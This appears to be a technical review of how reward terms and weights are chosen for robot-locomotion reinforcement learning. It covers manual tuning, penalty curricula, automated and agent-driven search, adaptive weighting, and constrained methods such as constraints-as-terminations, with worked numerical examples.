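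Hand-designed dense rewards are no longer the only practical choice for simple lifting. *Skill2Real* (2026), in which AI agents learn reusable skills and then how to apply them, reports 98% success on robosuite's cube-lifting task with one model and 95% with another. Demonstrations seem to help most when a hand must first reach an object. *DexRepNet++* pre-trains its grasping policy on demonstrations and then improves it with reinforcement learning, but trains in-hand reorientation and handover from scratch on dense rewards.

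## How are the weights chosen?

Engineers usually choose reward weights by hand. They train a policy, watch it move in simulation, change a weight or two and train again. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, because doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore fixed the penalty for ending an episode early at 1 and tuned the other weights relative to it.

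### Training, watching and adjusting

Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to tune the reward for ANYmal's walking policies. One training session took four hours on a desktop computer, so at most 12 sessions fit into two days when run one after another.

The reward for getting up after a fall took about a week to tune. Learning to stand up was no harder than the other tasks. The team spent most of the week preventing hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts, which they found difficult to express as penalties. The person doing the tuning had no previous experience with real robots, so the week probably overstates how hard the task is.

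The discount factor needed tuning too. For walking, the team used 0.9988, which halves the value of a reward after 5.77 seconds. With a half-life of about 2 seconds, the robot walked almost as well but stood less naturally. They explain that a longer horizon increases the penalty on standing torque relative to moving torque. Weights tuned at one discount factor may therefore not suit another.

Newer rewards have more weights to tune. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites an earlier reward with 16 terms and 11 distinct weights. Trying three values of each weight in every combination would take 177,147 training runs, or about five years at 15 minutes each. Engineers therefore change a few weights at a time and rely on judgement for the rest.

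### Raising penalties during training

Hwangbo and colleagues found that no fixed weight on the joint torque and velocity penalties worked well. Low weights produced unnatural motion, and high weights produced a robot that stood still. When movement is heavily penalized, standing earns more reward than the clumsy steps of an untrained robot, so the policy learns to stand still.

This is why they raised their penalties gradually, a schedule called a penalty curriculum. They multiplied every penalty by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes after each update of the policy:

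k ← k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1, so k climbs quickly at first and then levels off.

| Updates | k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The task term keeps its full weight throughout. Torque that incurs a penalty of 0.1 at the end of training incurs only 0.03 at the start, so the robot can learn to walk before it learns to walk gently. The same factor, 0.3 at the start, also scales the random disturbances.

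The schedule adds two numbers to tune, both fairly easy to set. If the starting value is too high, the robot stands still within the first hundred updates. The exponent should bring k to about 0.9 or more by the end of training, which takes roughly 800 updates at 0.997. An algorithm that needs fewer updates therefore needs a different exponent, or training will end with weak penalties.

Seo and colleagues instead tie the schedule to progress, measured by episode length. This measure is imperfect because a robot that stands still also survives, so the tracking reward has to get the robot moving before the penalties become heavy.

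With any curriculum, the total reward can fall while the robot improves, because the penalties have grown. Speed error and torque in physical units are better measures of progress.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A designer who tries many rewards with one learning algorithm and keeps the best may end up with a reward that works only with that algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In computational experiments and a controlled study that imitated how experts normally design rewards, they found that rewards can overfit to an algorithm and to its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

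The study also found that the experts tended to set rewards by judging how good each action was in each situation, which is a mistake because the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. For example, the cube-lifting reward ranks lifting above holding at any single step but not over a whole episode, so the best policy never lifts.

Reward weights may overfit to the algorithm they were tuned with, which makes published weights risky to copy and can bias comparisons between algorithms. Seo and colleagues' short reward produced walking with PPO, FastSAC and FastTD3, which suggests that a short reward can work well across algorithms. PPO learned more slowly than the other two, probably because of the algorithm itself, though a reward developed mainly with FastSAC and FastTD3 could also contribute.

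### Tuning by an AI agent

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) gave most of the tuning to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The human set broad goals, and the agent edited the reward, launched runs on four graphics cards, read the logs and chose the next experiments. Over 14 waves and more than 70 runs, it trained DHAV1, a 12-joint quadruped, to follow speed commands on rough ground in simulation.

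In the first wave, penalties almost cancelled the tracking reward. The agent weakened them and later added terms from a public codebase, including one that rewards a diagonal gait. The right value for one weight depended on the others. In wave 7, the agent tried weights of −10 on body height and tilt and −0.1 on contact force. The policy collapsed, and every episode ended with the body on the ground. Several waves later, the best reward used the same height and tilt weights, but with higher tracking weights and a much smaller contact penalty.

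These runs come from the later waves. The two tracking weights are for linear and turning speed.

| Reward | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking 7 and 3.5, gait 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| Gait lowered to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| Height penalty raised to −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| Gait 0.5, height and tilt −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| The same, with a stronger penalty on uneven air time | 153.4 | 0.263 |
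| The best reward, but gait 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |
| The best reward, but tracking 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The robot tracked its commands worst in the run with the highest total reward. Raising both tracking weights by a seventh raised the total by 13%, about as much as it would have risen if the robot's behavior hadn't changed. Khandelwal and Gupta therefore compared runs by velocity error, which is calculated without the weights. They don't explain why tracking got worse. It may be because the higher tracking weights made the stability penalties relatively weaker, and those penalties seem to help the robot hold a stance from which it can follow commands.

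The agent tried gait weights from 0 to 2.5, and the error was lowest at 0.5, though the differences were small. Stronger penalties on height and tilt improved tracking up to −10 but were destructive at −12. Neither lowering the gait weight to 0.5 nor strengthening the height penalty reduced the error by itself. The error fell only when the agent combined both changes with a stronger tilt penalty.

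Khandelwal and Gupta repeated the best run on three graphics cards until they had obtained the same error, 0.263, five times. Identical results suggest that the runs shared a random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in training. If so, the repeats show that the computation is repeatable, but not how much the error varies by chance. A drop from 0.266 to 0.263 could easily be due to chance.

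The agent also spent much of the project dealing with a physics engine that kept freezing on terrain with boxes and stairs. The agent switched to bumps and slopes, so the best reward is tuned for ground without stairs.

### Searching over weights

The simplest automatic method is a grid search, which trains a policy for every combination of a few values. In *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, Kim, Kim and Park (2023) searched over the two weights they considered most important, for speed and torque. They divided 4,088 simulated ANYmal robots into 28 groups of 146, one for each combination of four speed weights and seven torque weights. They trained a separate policy in each group and ranked the policies with a "gait score" based on torque, speed, tilt and distance covered.

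ANYmal's scores peaked near the middle of the grid, in similar places on rough ground and on stairs. The scores of the team's own 260 kg quadruped dropped abruptly instead of forming a peak. At the lowest speed weight, 2, it stood still whatever the torque weight. A grid can reveal such a drop, which an engineer who changes one weight at a time might miss. But each added weight multiplies the number of policies. A third weight with seven values would raise it from 28 to 196, and with the same number of simulated robots, each policy would learn from only about 20.

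Population-based training (PBT) avoids running every setting to the end. It trains several policies at once, each with its own reward weights. At intervals, it replaces the worst policies with copies of the best ones and slightly changes the copies' reward weights. A search with eight policies in parallel occupies eight machines for about the length of one run, while a grid of 28 settings would need 28 full runs. Petrenko and colleagues used this method in DexPBT to train arm-and-hand policies.

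Because the weights change during training, the method can produce a schedule, much like a penalty curriculum, but the final weights may not work for a new policy trained from scratch. The method also favours policies that score well at the next comparison, so it can discard one that learns slowly but would have ended up better.

A more general approach treats training as a black box. Each step trains a policy with a candidate reward, scores it, and uses the results so far to choose the next candidate. This requires many training runs. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) allowed 72 for each locomotion task and 128 for each manipulation task. In its method, ARBO, a language-model agent writes each reward as code, so the search can change the terms as well as the weights.

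Earlier methods of this kind follow a fixed rule, such as improving the best reward so far. Li and colleagues examined one such search and found that 77% of its 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward nor influenced a later attempt. ARBO keeps the score, the learning curve of each term and any error message from every run. The agent decides which of these to consult and writes notes on what went wrong. A fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

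On ten tasks with two simulated robot hands, ARBO's rewards produced an average success rate of 92%. Five other search methods with the same budget and language model reached between 64% and 79%, and training on success alone reached 1.4%. ARBO also led on four walking tasks with ANYmal and Cassie, but there the other methods closed most of the gap by the end.

The result depends on the language model. The method produced almost no gain with a model that doesn't reason before answering. It also still takes a lot of training, which Li and colleagues estimate at hundreds of hours for a full search on such tasks.

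### Adjusting weights while the robot learns

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's method, ROGER, recalculates the weights at every time step from how close the robot is to a limit. The designer chooses the limit in physical units, such as 0.2 radians of body roll. For each penalty i, the method divides a cautious estimate of its size, R̃ᵢ, by its limit τᵢ and squares the result. The estimate allows for three standard deviations of random variation. As long as these squares add up to less than 1, the weights are

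- penalty i: (R̃ᵢ/τᵢ)²
- task: 1 − Σ (R̃ᵢ/τᵢ)²

Suppose the limits on roll and pitch are both 0.2 radians, and the estimates are 0.1 for roll and 0.04 for pitch. The roll penalty gets a weight of 0.25, the pitch penalty 0.04 and the task 0.71. If the roll estimate rises to 0.18, the roll weight rises to 0.81 and the task weight falls to 0.15. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the task weight is zero and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt.

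The team compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg quadruped. When trained on speed alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees. Only ROGER and two other methods kept it almost entirely within the limits. ROGER reached 0.6 m/s, as fast as training on speed alone, while the other two reached about 0.3 m/s. The paper describes this as 50% more, but it is about twice the speed. One of the two slower methods used a fixed penalty that the team chose by grid search.

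ROGER then trained a real B1 from scratch. In five trials of almost an hour each, including resets, the robot never fell. It reached 0.1 m/s after about 10 minutes and 0.3 m/s after about 40, and its roll and pitch stayed below 10 degrees.

The set-up made this easier, because a rhythm generator drove the legs, the sideways hip joints were fixed, and the robot explored by changing its gait between episodes instead of adding noise to every action. ROGER's theory also assumes that the best gait incurs almost no penalty. This is plausible for a tilt penalty but not for a torque penalty, because walking always needs torque.

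A simulated hopper broke this assumption, but with ROGER it still hopped 20% further than with the standard weights and used 57% less torque. However, the method could no longer rule out falls. The designer still has to choose the limits, but an engineer can usually say how far a robot may tilt more easily than how many points to deduct for each degree of tilt.

### Putting the task first

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) gives the task strict priority over another term. With a weighted sum, the policy maximises J − λF, where J is the task return, F is the energy used and λ is the energy weight, so it may accept a lower J to save energy. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, instead minimise F among the policies with the highest possible J.

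Nobody knows the highest possible J in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task alone for comparison. The main policy maximises αJ − F. The weight α rises when the main policy does worse on the task than the second policy, and falls when it does better.

Mahankali and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go1 to run as fast as possible. They compared EIPO with ordinary PPO at nine energy weights, one of them zero, and trained each version three times.

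| Method | Peak speed in simulation |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 m/s |
| PPO, no energy penalty | 2.12 m/s |
| PPO, eight energy weights above zero | 1.37 to 1.64 m/s |

Strict priority can't explain why EIPO beat training on speed alone, since no energy term can raise the highest possible speed. PPO trained on speed alone must have stopped short of the best policy, and the changing energy term probably helped EIPO search for a better one. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that EIPO did better because of its adaptive weight, but they did not test this.

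On the real robot, EIPO reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating, compared with 1.5 m/s for PPO. The comparison is biased in favour of EIPO because the team judged the fastest PPO policies unsafe to run and deployed a slower one.

EIPO still needs some tuning. The team started λ at 0.005 for some tasks and 0.0002 for others. Strict priority can also be the wrong preference. If a robot could gain a hundredth of a metre per second by doubling its energy use, EIPO would in principle favour that change, which many users would not want.

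### Separate critics and weights chosen afterwards

An ordinary critic predicts the return of the whole weighted sum, so changing a weight makes its predictions wrong. It also tends to learn the largest terms best. With a separate critic for each group of terms, engineers can measure how much better or worse an action turned out for that group. They can then scale these results to a similar size before weighting and adding them, so the group weights express priorities with less distortion from the terms' units.

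*SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the AgiBot X2 humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using three critics, one each for the task, safe footholds and human-like style. Removing the foothold reward hurt performance badly, but they did not compare three critics with one combined critic, so the results don't show how much the separate critics help. Designers also still have to set the reward weights within each critic's group.

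Multi-objective training can let engineers choose the weights after training. In one version, each simulated robot gets random reward weights, which the policy and critic observe. The resulting policy adjusts its behavior to the weights, so an engineer can ask for more speed or less torque without retraining, much as Margolis and Agrawal's policy accepts a stepping frequency as a command.

The drawback is that with 11 weights, most combinations never appear in training, so the policy has to generalise. Thousands of robots can sample nearly every useful combination when there are only two weights, so a practical compromise is to vary only a few, or one for each group of terms.

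### Terms that tolerate a wrong weight

Designers can also make tuning easier by using terms whose weights matter less. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run. They added three common terms, for an upright body, body height and leg posture, either directly or in potential-based form. A direct term rewards good posture at every step, while a potential-based term rewards only improvements in posture. They varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value.

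The potential-based terms were far less sensitive to these changes. Large weights on the direct terms made the policy maintain its posture at the expense of running. The direct reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. Potential-based terms also made training more consistent, with a variance in final return of 0.95 across ten runs, compared with 1.9 for direct terms. They sped up learning only slightly.

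Jeon and colleagues changed the usual formula by setting its discount factor to 1, because training was unstable otherwise. This gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Working through the sum shows how much remains. With γ = 0.99 for the return, the changes in potential over a long episode add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The policy can't change the first part. The second part is an ordinary direct term at one hundredth of the weight, so even at ten times its tuned weight of 1, a potential-based term shifts the goal only as much as a direct term with a weight of 0.1. The tuned direct weights were 5 for staying upright, 2 for height and 1 for leg posture.

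The same property makes potential-based terms poor at enforcing a style. With a target body height of 0.60 m, the robot ran at a body height of 0.596 m using the direct term and 0.639 m using the potential-based term. The evidence covers only one simulated robot and three terms.

### What no weighting can fix

Some trade-offs can't win under any weights. Suppose a robot has three gaits, scored from 0 to 1 on speed and economy.

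| Gait | Speed | Economy | Sum at equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Walk | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Creep | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

If the weights add up to 1, the walk always scores 0.45, while either the sprint or the creep always scores at least 0.55. As the engineer raises the speed weight, the highest-scoring gait switches directly from the creep to the sprint. No choice of weights gives the walk the highest score, even though neither of the other gaits is better on both measures.

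The weighted sum is right if only averages matter, because a robot that sprinted half the time and crept the other half would average 0.55 on both measures and beat the walk. But most users who want a robot to walk would not accept that mixture. Multiplying the scores selects the walk, and so would a limit on energy use, which replaces a weight. Multi-objective training that uses weighted sums also misses gaits like the walk, because it learns only gaits that win under some set of weights.

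A sudden jump in behaviour doesn't prove that no good compromise exists. The lack of one might explain the sharp drop in Kim, Kim and Park's scores, but their heavy robot may also have stood still because it never learned to walk well enough for walking to earn more reward than standing still.

Automatic search has a different limit, because someone must design the score that ranks the policies. Kim, Kim and Park's gait score is itself a formula that balances torque, speed and stability. Li and colleagues' score for walking counts only tracking errors and falls, so it wouldn't penalise a policy that shook while following its commands perfectly. They acknowledge that their text-only records can miss unnatural movement.

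A score is still easier to design than a reward. The robot doesn't have to learn from the score, so it can be sparse, cover whole episodes and use physical units. An engineer can rank policies by falls per hour or joules per metre, even though an untrained robot would learn little from either. The score can also include tests that would be too slow to run at every training step, such as pushes from many directions.

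A search that keeps the best of 128 runs will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Training the chosen reward again with several new random seeds takes little compute compared with the search and shows how much of the score was luck.

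## Can constraints replace penalty terms?

A limit can make the walk a better choice than both the sprint and the creep, which no weighting could do. If the engineer asks for the fastest gait with an economy of at least 0.4, the sprint fails the limit and the walk is faster than the creep. Constrained reinforcement learning trains policies to maximise a return within such limits.

### Limits instead of weights

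The standard form of the problem is

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every cost k

Here J is the usual return of the policy π, Jₖ is the discounted sum of cost k over an episode, and dₖ is the limit on that sum. A cost can be a physical quantity, such as the speed of a slipping foot, or an indicator that equals 1 when a joint exceeds its rated torque and 0 otherwise.

An engineer can't predict how much torque a robot will use from a torque weight of 0.00002 alone, because the result also depends on the other weights, the robot's mass and the terrain. The engineer has to train a policy to find out. A limit of 20 Nm can come straight from the motor's data sheet. It also keeps its meaning when other parts of the reward change, whereas doubling the tracking weight halves the importance of every penalty relative to tracking.

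A limit has no effect on behaviour that stays well below it. For example, a 20 Nm torque limit alone does not favour 5 Nm over 19 Nm. This is fine if the motor can safely deliver 19 Nm, but it does not save energy, so most constrained methods keep one or two penalty terms.

### One reward coefficient for seven robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking policies for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, which weigh from 11 to 135 kg. Their reward has three terms, for following the command, low torque and smooth actions. The other requirements became 11 constraints. Six of these cap how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its allowed range or a foot breaking the prescribed trot. Most of the others cap an average, such as foot-slip speed.

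They enforce the limits with a logarithmic barrier, which changes the objective to

J(π) + Σₖ log(dₖ − Jₖ(π)) / t

The logarithm drops steeply as a cost approaches its limit. The barrier therefore acts like a penalty with a weight of 1/(t × (dₖ − Jₖ)), which grows as the remaining room shrinks. Suppose the limit allows a joint to be out of range 2.5% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.99 this gives dₖ = 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5. With t = 100, the weight is 0.005 when the cost is 0.5, 0.1 when it is 2.4, and 1 when it is 2.49. (Kim and colleagues also rescale each cost, which changes these numbers but not the pattern.)

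An untrained robot breaks most of the limits, which makes the limit minus the cost negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. Kim and colleagues therefore temporarily raise each broken limit to the current cost plus 2% of the final limit. If the final limit is 2.5 and the robot's cost is 40, the temporary limit is 40.05, and it tightens as the cost falls.

The command and smoothness coefficients stayed at 10 and 0.06 for all seven robots. Only the torque coefficient changed, from 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah to 0.001 for Atlas. The team also adjusted several limits. Foot clearance depended on the robot's size, Atlas was allowed more foot slip, and its hip range came from videos of the real robot walking.

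For comparison, they tuned an ordinary 12-term reward on their quadruped Raibo and applied it to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, with only an automatic mass correction to the torque term. Tracking became much worse and the legs strayed from their normal posture, because several terms had quite different values on the heavier robot. The constrained version tracked about equally well on both robots.

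On Raibo, the 12-term reward tracked more accurately than Kim and colleagues' method, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498. Most of the gap came from the shape of the tracking term. When they gave their method an exponential kernel, its error fell to 0.367.

In a small tuning exercise, they also trained a quadruped on speed and torque alone, and it scraped its body on the ground, slipped and didn't trot. Fixing all three faults took nine rounds of training with penalties and three with constraints.

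| Method | Rounds | Speed reward | Foot slip | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 0.94 | 1.10 m/s | 0.50 |
| Penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.12 m/s | 0.03 |
| Constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.09 m/s | 0.024 |

The exercise probably overstates the advantage of constraints, since an experienced engineer might not have started with a contact weight of 1 when the weight needed was 10,000. But it shows why limits are easier to guess than weights. The slip limit was the most slip the engineer would accept, 0.1 m/s.

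### A violation as a chance of ending the return

The barrier method needs a critic that predicts the future total of every cost. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with Constraints as Terminations. When the robot violates a constraint, its future rewards stop with probability δ. This punishes the robot only if those rewards are positive. If they were negative, stopping them would benefit the robot, just as falling can let it escape future penalties, so the method assumes that rewards are never negative.

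The probability is

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ × min(cᵢ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1)

where cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i (zero if it doesn't), cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest violation in recent training data, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit.

Take a joint with a limit of 20 Nm and p = 0.25, the values that Kordos and colleagues use for the Unitree Go2. Suppose the joint delivers 26 Nm and the largest recent violation is 12 Nm. Then

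δ = 0.25 × 6/12 = 0.125

The algorithm multiplies the step's reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ = 0.875. If the robot earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its return without violations is 100. A single 6 Nm violation at the first step lowers it to 87.5. If the joint exceeds the limit by 6 Nm at every step, the factors multiply and the return is 0.875/(1 − 0.99 × 0.875), or about 6.5.

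| Joint torque | δ | Return after one such step | Return if every step is like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nm or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 Nm | 0.021 | 97.9 | 32 |
| 26 Nm | 0.125 | 87.5 | 6.5 |
| 32 Nm or more | 0.25 | 75 | 2.9 |

A brief violation can therefore be worthwhile if it prevents a fall, but habitual violations greatly reduce the total reward. The simulated robot also keeps moving after a violation, because δ only changes how the algorithm adds up rewards. The robot can then learn to get back within the limit, which it couldn't if the simulator reset it each time.

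Because violations are divided by a running maximum, a given violation is penalized more as the maximum falls. Once the largest recent violation has fallen from 12 to 3 Nm, exceeding the limit by 1 Nm gives δ = 0.083, the same as exceeding it by 4 Nm did earlier. The division also removes the units, so torque and acceleration limits need no separate weights.

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out two side effects of the formula. Because δ is a maximum, a robot that breaks five limits at once loses reward only for the worst violation. Any ordinary penalty left in the reward also shrinks when the robot breaks a limit. At δ = 0.25, a smoothness penalty of 0.4 becomes 0.3, and under a limit with p = 1 it can vanish. They recommend turning each remaining penalty into a bounded positive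 reward. Their own policy, for a quadruped with an arm on simulated lunar ground, cut the time spent beyond its soft limits by up to a factor of ten compared with an unconstrained policy.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not exceed 3 Nm. They treated knee and body collisions and hard foot impacts as hard limits, with p = 1. The other limits were soft, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, the policies exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. An earlier method that penalises only the excess exceeded the limit 8% of the time and tracked commands less well. However, the team used their own reimplementation of that method and had to treat the gait terms differently to make it converge.

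The real robot then attempted stairs (both forwards and sideways), a slope, and a platform about as high as its body. Motion-capture cameras supplied its position. Each figure below covers 160 attempts.

| Version | Success | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking as a reward, style limits on flat ground only | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Tracking also as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

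The style limits require the robot to keep its body level, which is hard to reconcile with climbing a platform. A constraint still applies when it is poorly chosen.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) later applied the method to Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted the idea to algorithms that reuse old data.

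### Dropping the reward altogether

When Chane-Sane and colleagues turned velocity tracking into a constraint, nothing task-specific remained in the reward. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, go a step further and set the reward to zero. The policy maximises

Σₖ λₖ E[Σₜ γᵗ gₖ]

where gₖ is positive when the robot satisfies constraint k and negative when it doesn't. The λₖ are Lagrange multipliers, which act as weights. They start at zero. At intervals the algorithm raises λₖ if the policy is failing constraint k and lowers it, never below zero, if the policy has room to spare. A constraint that is hard to meet ends up with a large weight without anybody choosing one. This resembles the adaptive safety weights of Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, but here there is no separate task reward at all.

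Ishihara and colleagues used it to teach Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs on wheels, to stand up from arbitrary poses. They wrote five constraints:

- at the last step, every leg is within 0.001 rad and 1 mm of the upright pose
- the robot doesn't fall over
- its body doesn't touch the floor
- no hip joint turns faster than 2 rad/s
- the body is level at the end

The multiplier for avoiding falls settled early because the robot soon stopped falling. The multiplier for keeping the body level rose, then fell once the robot had learned to do this, while those for pose, contact and leg speed kept growing. On the real robot, the policy reached the upright pose from all 19 starting poses.

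Five hand-written rewards all failed at the task, even though the constrained policy in that comparison used only the pose and falling constraints. This is modest evidence, because the rewards were simple functions of the distance to the target pose with a fixed penalty for falling, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward would work. Constraints as Terminations also failed, possibly because several of the constraints apply only at the last step, when there are no future rewards left to lose.

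The constraints were also only roughly satisfied. With all five active, the body touched the floor during 0.6% of the motion and the fastest hip reached 1.67 rad/s, compared with 8.9 rad/s without the speed limit.

The approach fits tasks with a definite end state. Ishihara and colleagues doubt that it suits a task such as running as fast as possible, because the robot has no incentive to improve once it meets a constraint. They suggest combining constraints with a reward in such cases.

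### LoComposition

Kordos and colleagues combine the two in *LoComposition* and test each part separately. For the Unitree Go2, the reward is the usual velocity-tracking term, worth up to 1.5, minus 0.008 per watt of absolute mechanical power. It has no terms for air time, foot clearance or footfall order. Limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, action rate and body tilt are enforced as terminations. The policy receives a map of 13 × 11 ground heights around the robot.

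The energy weight is large enough to determine the gait. A Go2 weighs about 15 kg, so at 1 m/s a trot with a cost of transport of 0.28 uses about 41 watts, which reduces the reward by 0.33. A bound with a cost of transport of 1.18 would reduce it by 1.39, nearly the entire tracking reward. The weight reaches its full value after 12,000 training iterations.

The baseline is the Isaac Lab version of Rudin and colleagues' many-term reward. Kordos and colleagues trained each variant with 12 random seeds, except the one that replaces limits with penalties, which had three. "Terrain" is the average level the robots reached in a curriculum of stairs, slopes and rough ground. "Violations" is the share of time the robots exceeded the limit they broke most often.

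| Version | Speed error (m/s) | Terrain | Cost of transport | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-term baseline | 0.22 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| LoComposition | 0.19 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| without the energy term | 0.17 | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| without limits | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| with penalties in place of limits | 0.20 | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| with gait rules added as constraints | 0.23 | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
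| without the terrain map | 0.54 | 1.4 | – | 1.4% |

LoComposition cut the cost of transport by 56% and violations by 96% compared with the baseline on similar terrain. Part of that gap exists because the baseline was never trained on those limits or on mechanical power, so the comparisons within the method are more informative.

When the limits were not enforced, the robot exceeded at least one of them more than half the time. It even used more energy than the version without an energy term, because it had learned motions that work only in the simulator.

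Kordos and colleagues tested this question most directly by replacing the limits with penalties proportional to how far each limit was exceeded. They tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 50. Only a weight of 10 produced a stable trot, and that policy still exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as LoComposition, by up to 37.8 Nm.

This test was somewhat unfair to penalties because it used one weight for every limit, regardless of unit. Exceeding the torque limit by 5% brought a penalty of 10 points, while exceeding the acceleration limit of 800 rad/s² by 5% brought a penalty of 400. Weights scaled to each limit might have done much better on torque. The result is stronger evidence that constraints save the engineer from choosing those weights than that penalties can't work.

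The gait rules set air time and the number of feet on the ground, as Chane-Sane and colleagues had done. Adding them lowered terrain progress with or without the energy term. They also kept the robot bounding at three different air-time thresholds. The original scheme from *CaT*, which drops the rules on rough ground, reached a terrain level of 3.23 with a cost of transport of 1.10.

The best climber was the version without the energy term, which bounded. On the real Go2 the order reversed.

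| Course, at 1 m/s | Without the energy term | LoComposition |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm step, 20 cm step, 25% ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 12% ramp up, 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The bounding robot was in the air 22% to 26% of the time, which leaves little margin for timing errors. When Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the robot's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while LoComposition's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. They didn't run the many-term baseline on hardware, so the advantage over it has been shown only in simulation.

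The method also worked in simulation on Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYmal C. Kordos and colleagues changed only the limits, which they matched to each robot's motors, and the energy weight, which they scaled in proportion to mass. Both robots trotted, with costs of transport of 0.29 and 0.33.

### Choosing the limits

One objection is that limits need tuning just as weights do. Kim and colleagues would reply that a wrong limit is easy to spot and correct because it is in physical units such as metres or newton-metres. This is convincing for torque and joint speed, which manufacturers specify, but less so for smoothness. Kordos and colleagues limit joint acceleration to 800 rad/s², action rate to 80 and body tilt to 0.1 rad. Chane-Sane and colleagues used the same values on the much smaller Solo-12, so they can hardly be properties of the Go2's motors. Chane-Sane and colleagues also treated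 the tilt limit as a style rule, whereas Kordos and colleagues treat it as an operating limit, so LoComposition is not quite free of style rules.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* shows one way to set such limits. Its method, DeCap, takes the joint motion of an ordinary walking policy on the Unitree G1, then sets the leg limits near those values and the arm limits much lower. Well-tuned penalties came close to DeCap on most measures. In simulation, the robot exceeded its arm action-rate limit 0.18% of the time with penalties and 0.12% with DeCap, and the speed error was the same. The arms moved more smoothly with DeCap, though, and on the real robot it cut their action rate from 0.25 to 0.10 rad/s. The legs hardly differed.

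The constrained methods also have their own settings, such as the steepness of the barrier or the maximum termination probability. Kim and colleagues used one pair of barrier settings for all seven robots. With a barrier ten times steeper near the limit, the trained robot exceeded its limit on unwanted body motion. With a barrier ten times gentler, it stayed so far inside every limit that it tracked commands worse.

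### Limits that are too strict too soon

Strict limits can stop a robot from learning anything. When Chane-Sane and colleagues gave every limit p = 1 from the start, the policies earned zero return, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives a reward to learn from. Training also collapsed when DeCap began to discourage motions at 50% of their limits instead of the usual 70%, and violations of the arm acceleration limit rose from 0.1% to 3.5%.

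The rising termination probability and Kim and colleagues' loosened limits both solve this the way a penalty curriculum does, by starting out lenient. Constraints still need a schedule, but one schedule can cover every limit.

### What a limit doesn't guarantee

The three gaits show how a limit on an average can fail. A robot that sprints two-thirds of the time and creeps for the rest has an average economy of 0.4 and an average speed of 0.7, well above the walk's 0.45. If the limit applies only to the average, this mixture scores better than the walk. Similarly, a motor that overheats in bursts and rests in between can meet a limit on its average temperature.

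Kim and colleagues' probability limits are tighter but still allow violations. A 2.5% limit on a 12-joint robot that acts 100 times a second permits 30 out-of-range joint readings every second, and a reading 1 Nm over the torque limit counts the same as one 50 Nm over. In practice, Raibo stayed well below the permitted rate, exceeding the torque limit in 0.2% of joint readings during about 25 minutes outdoors.

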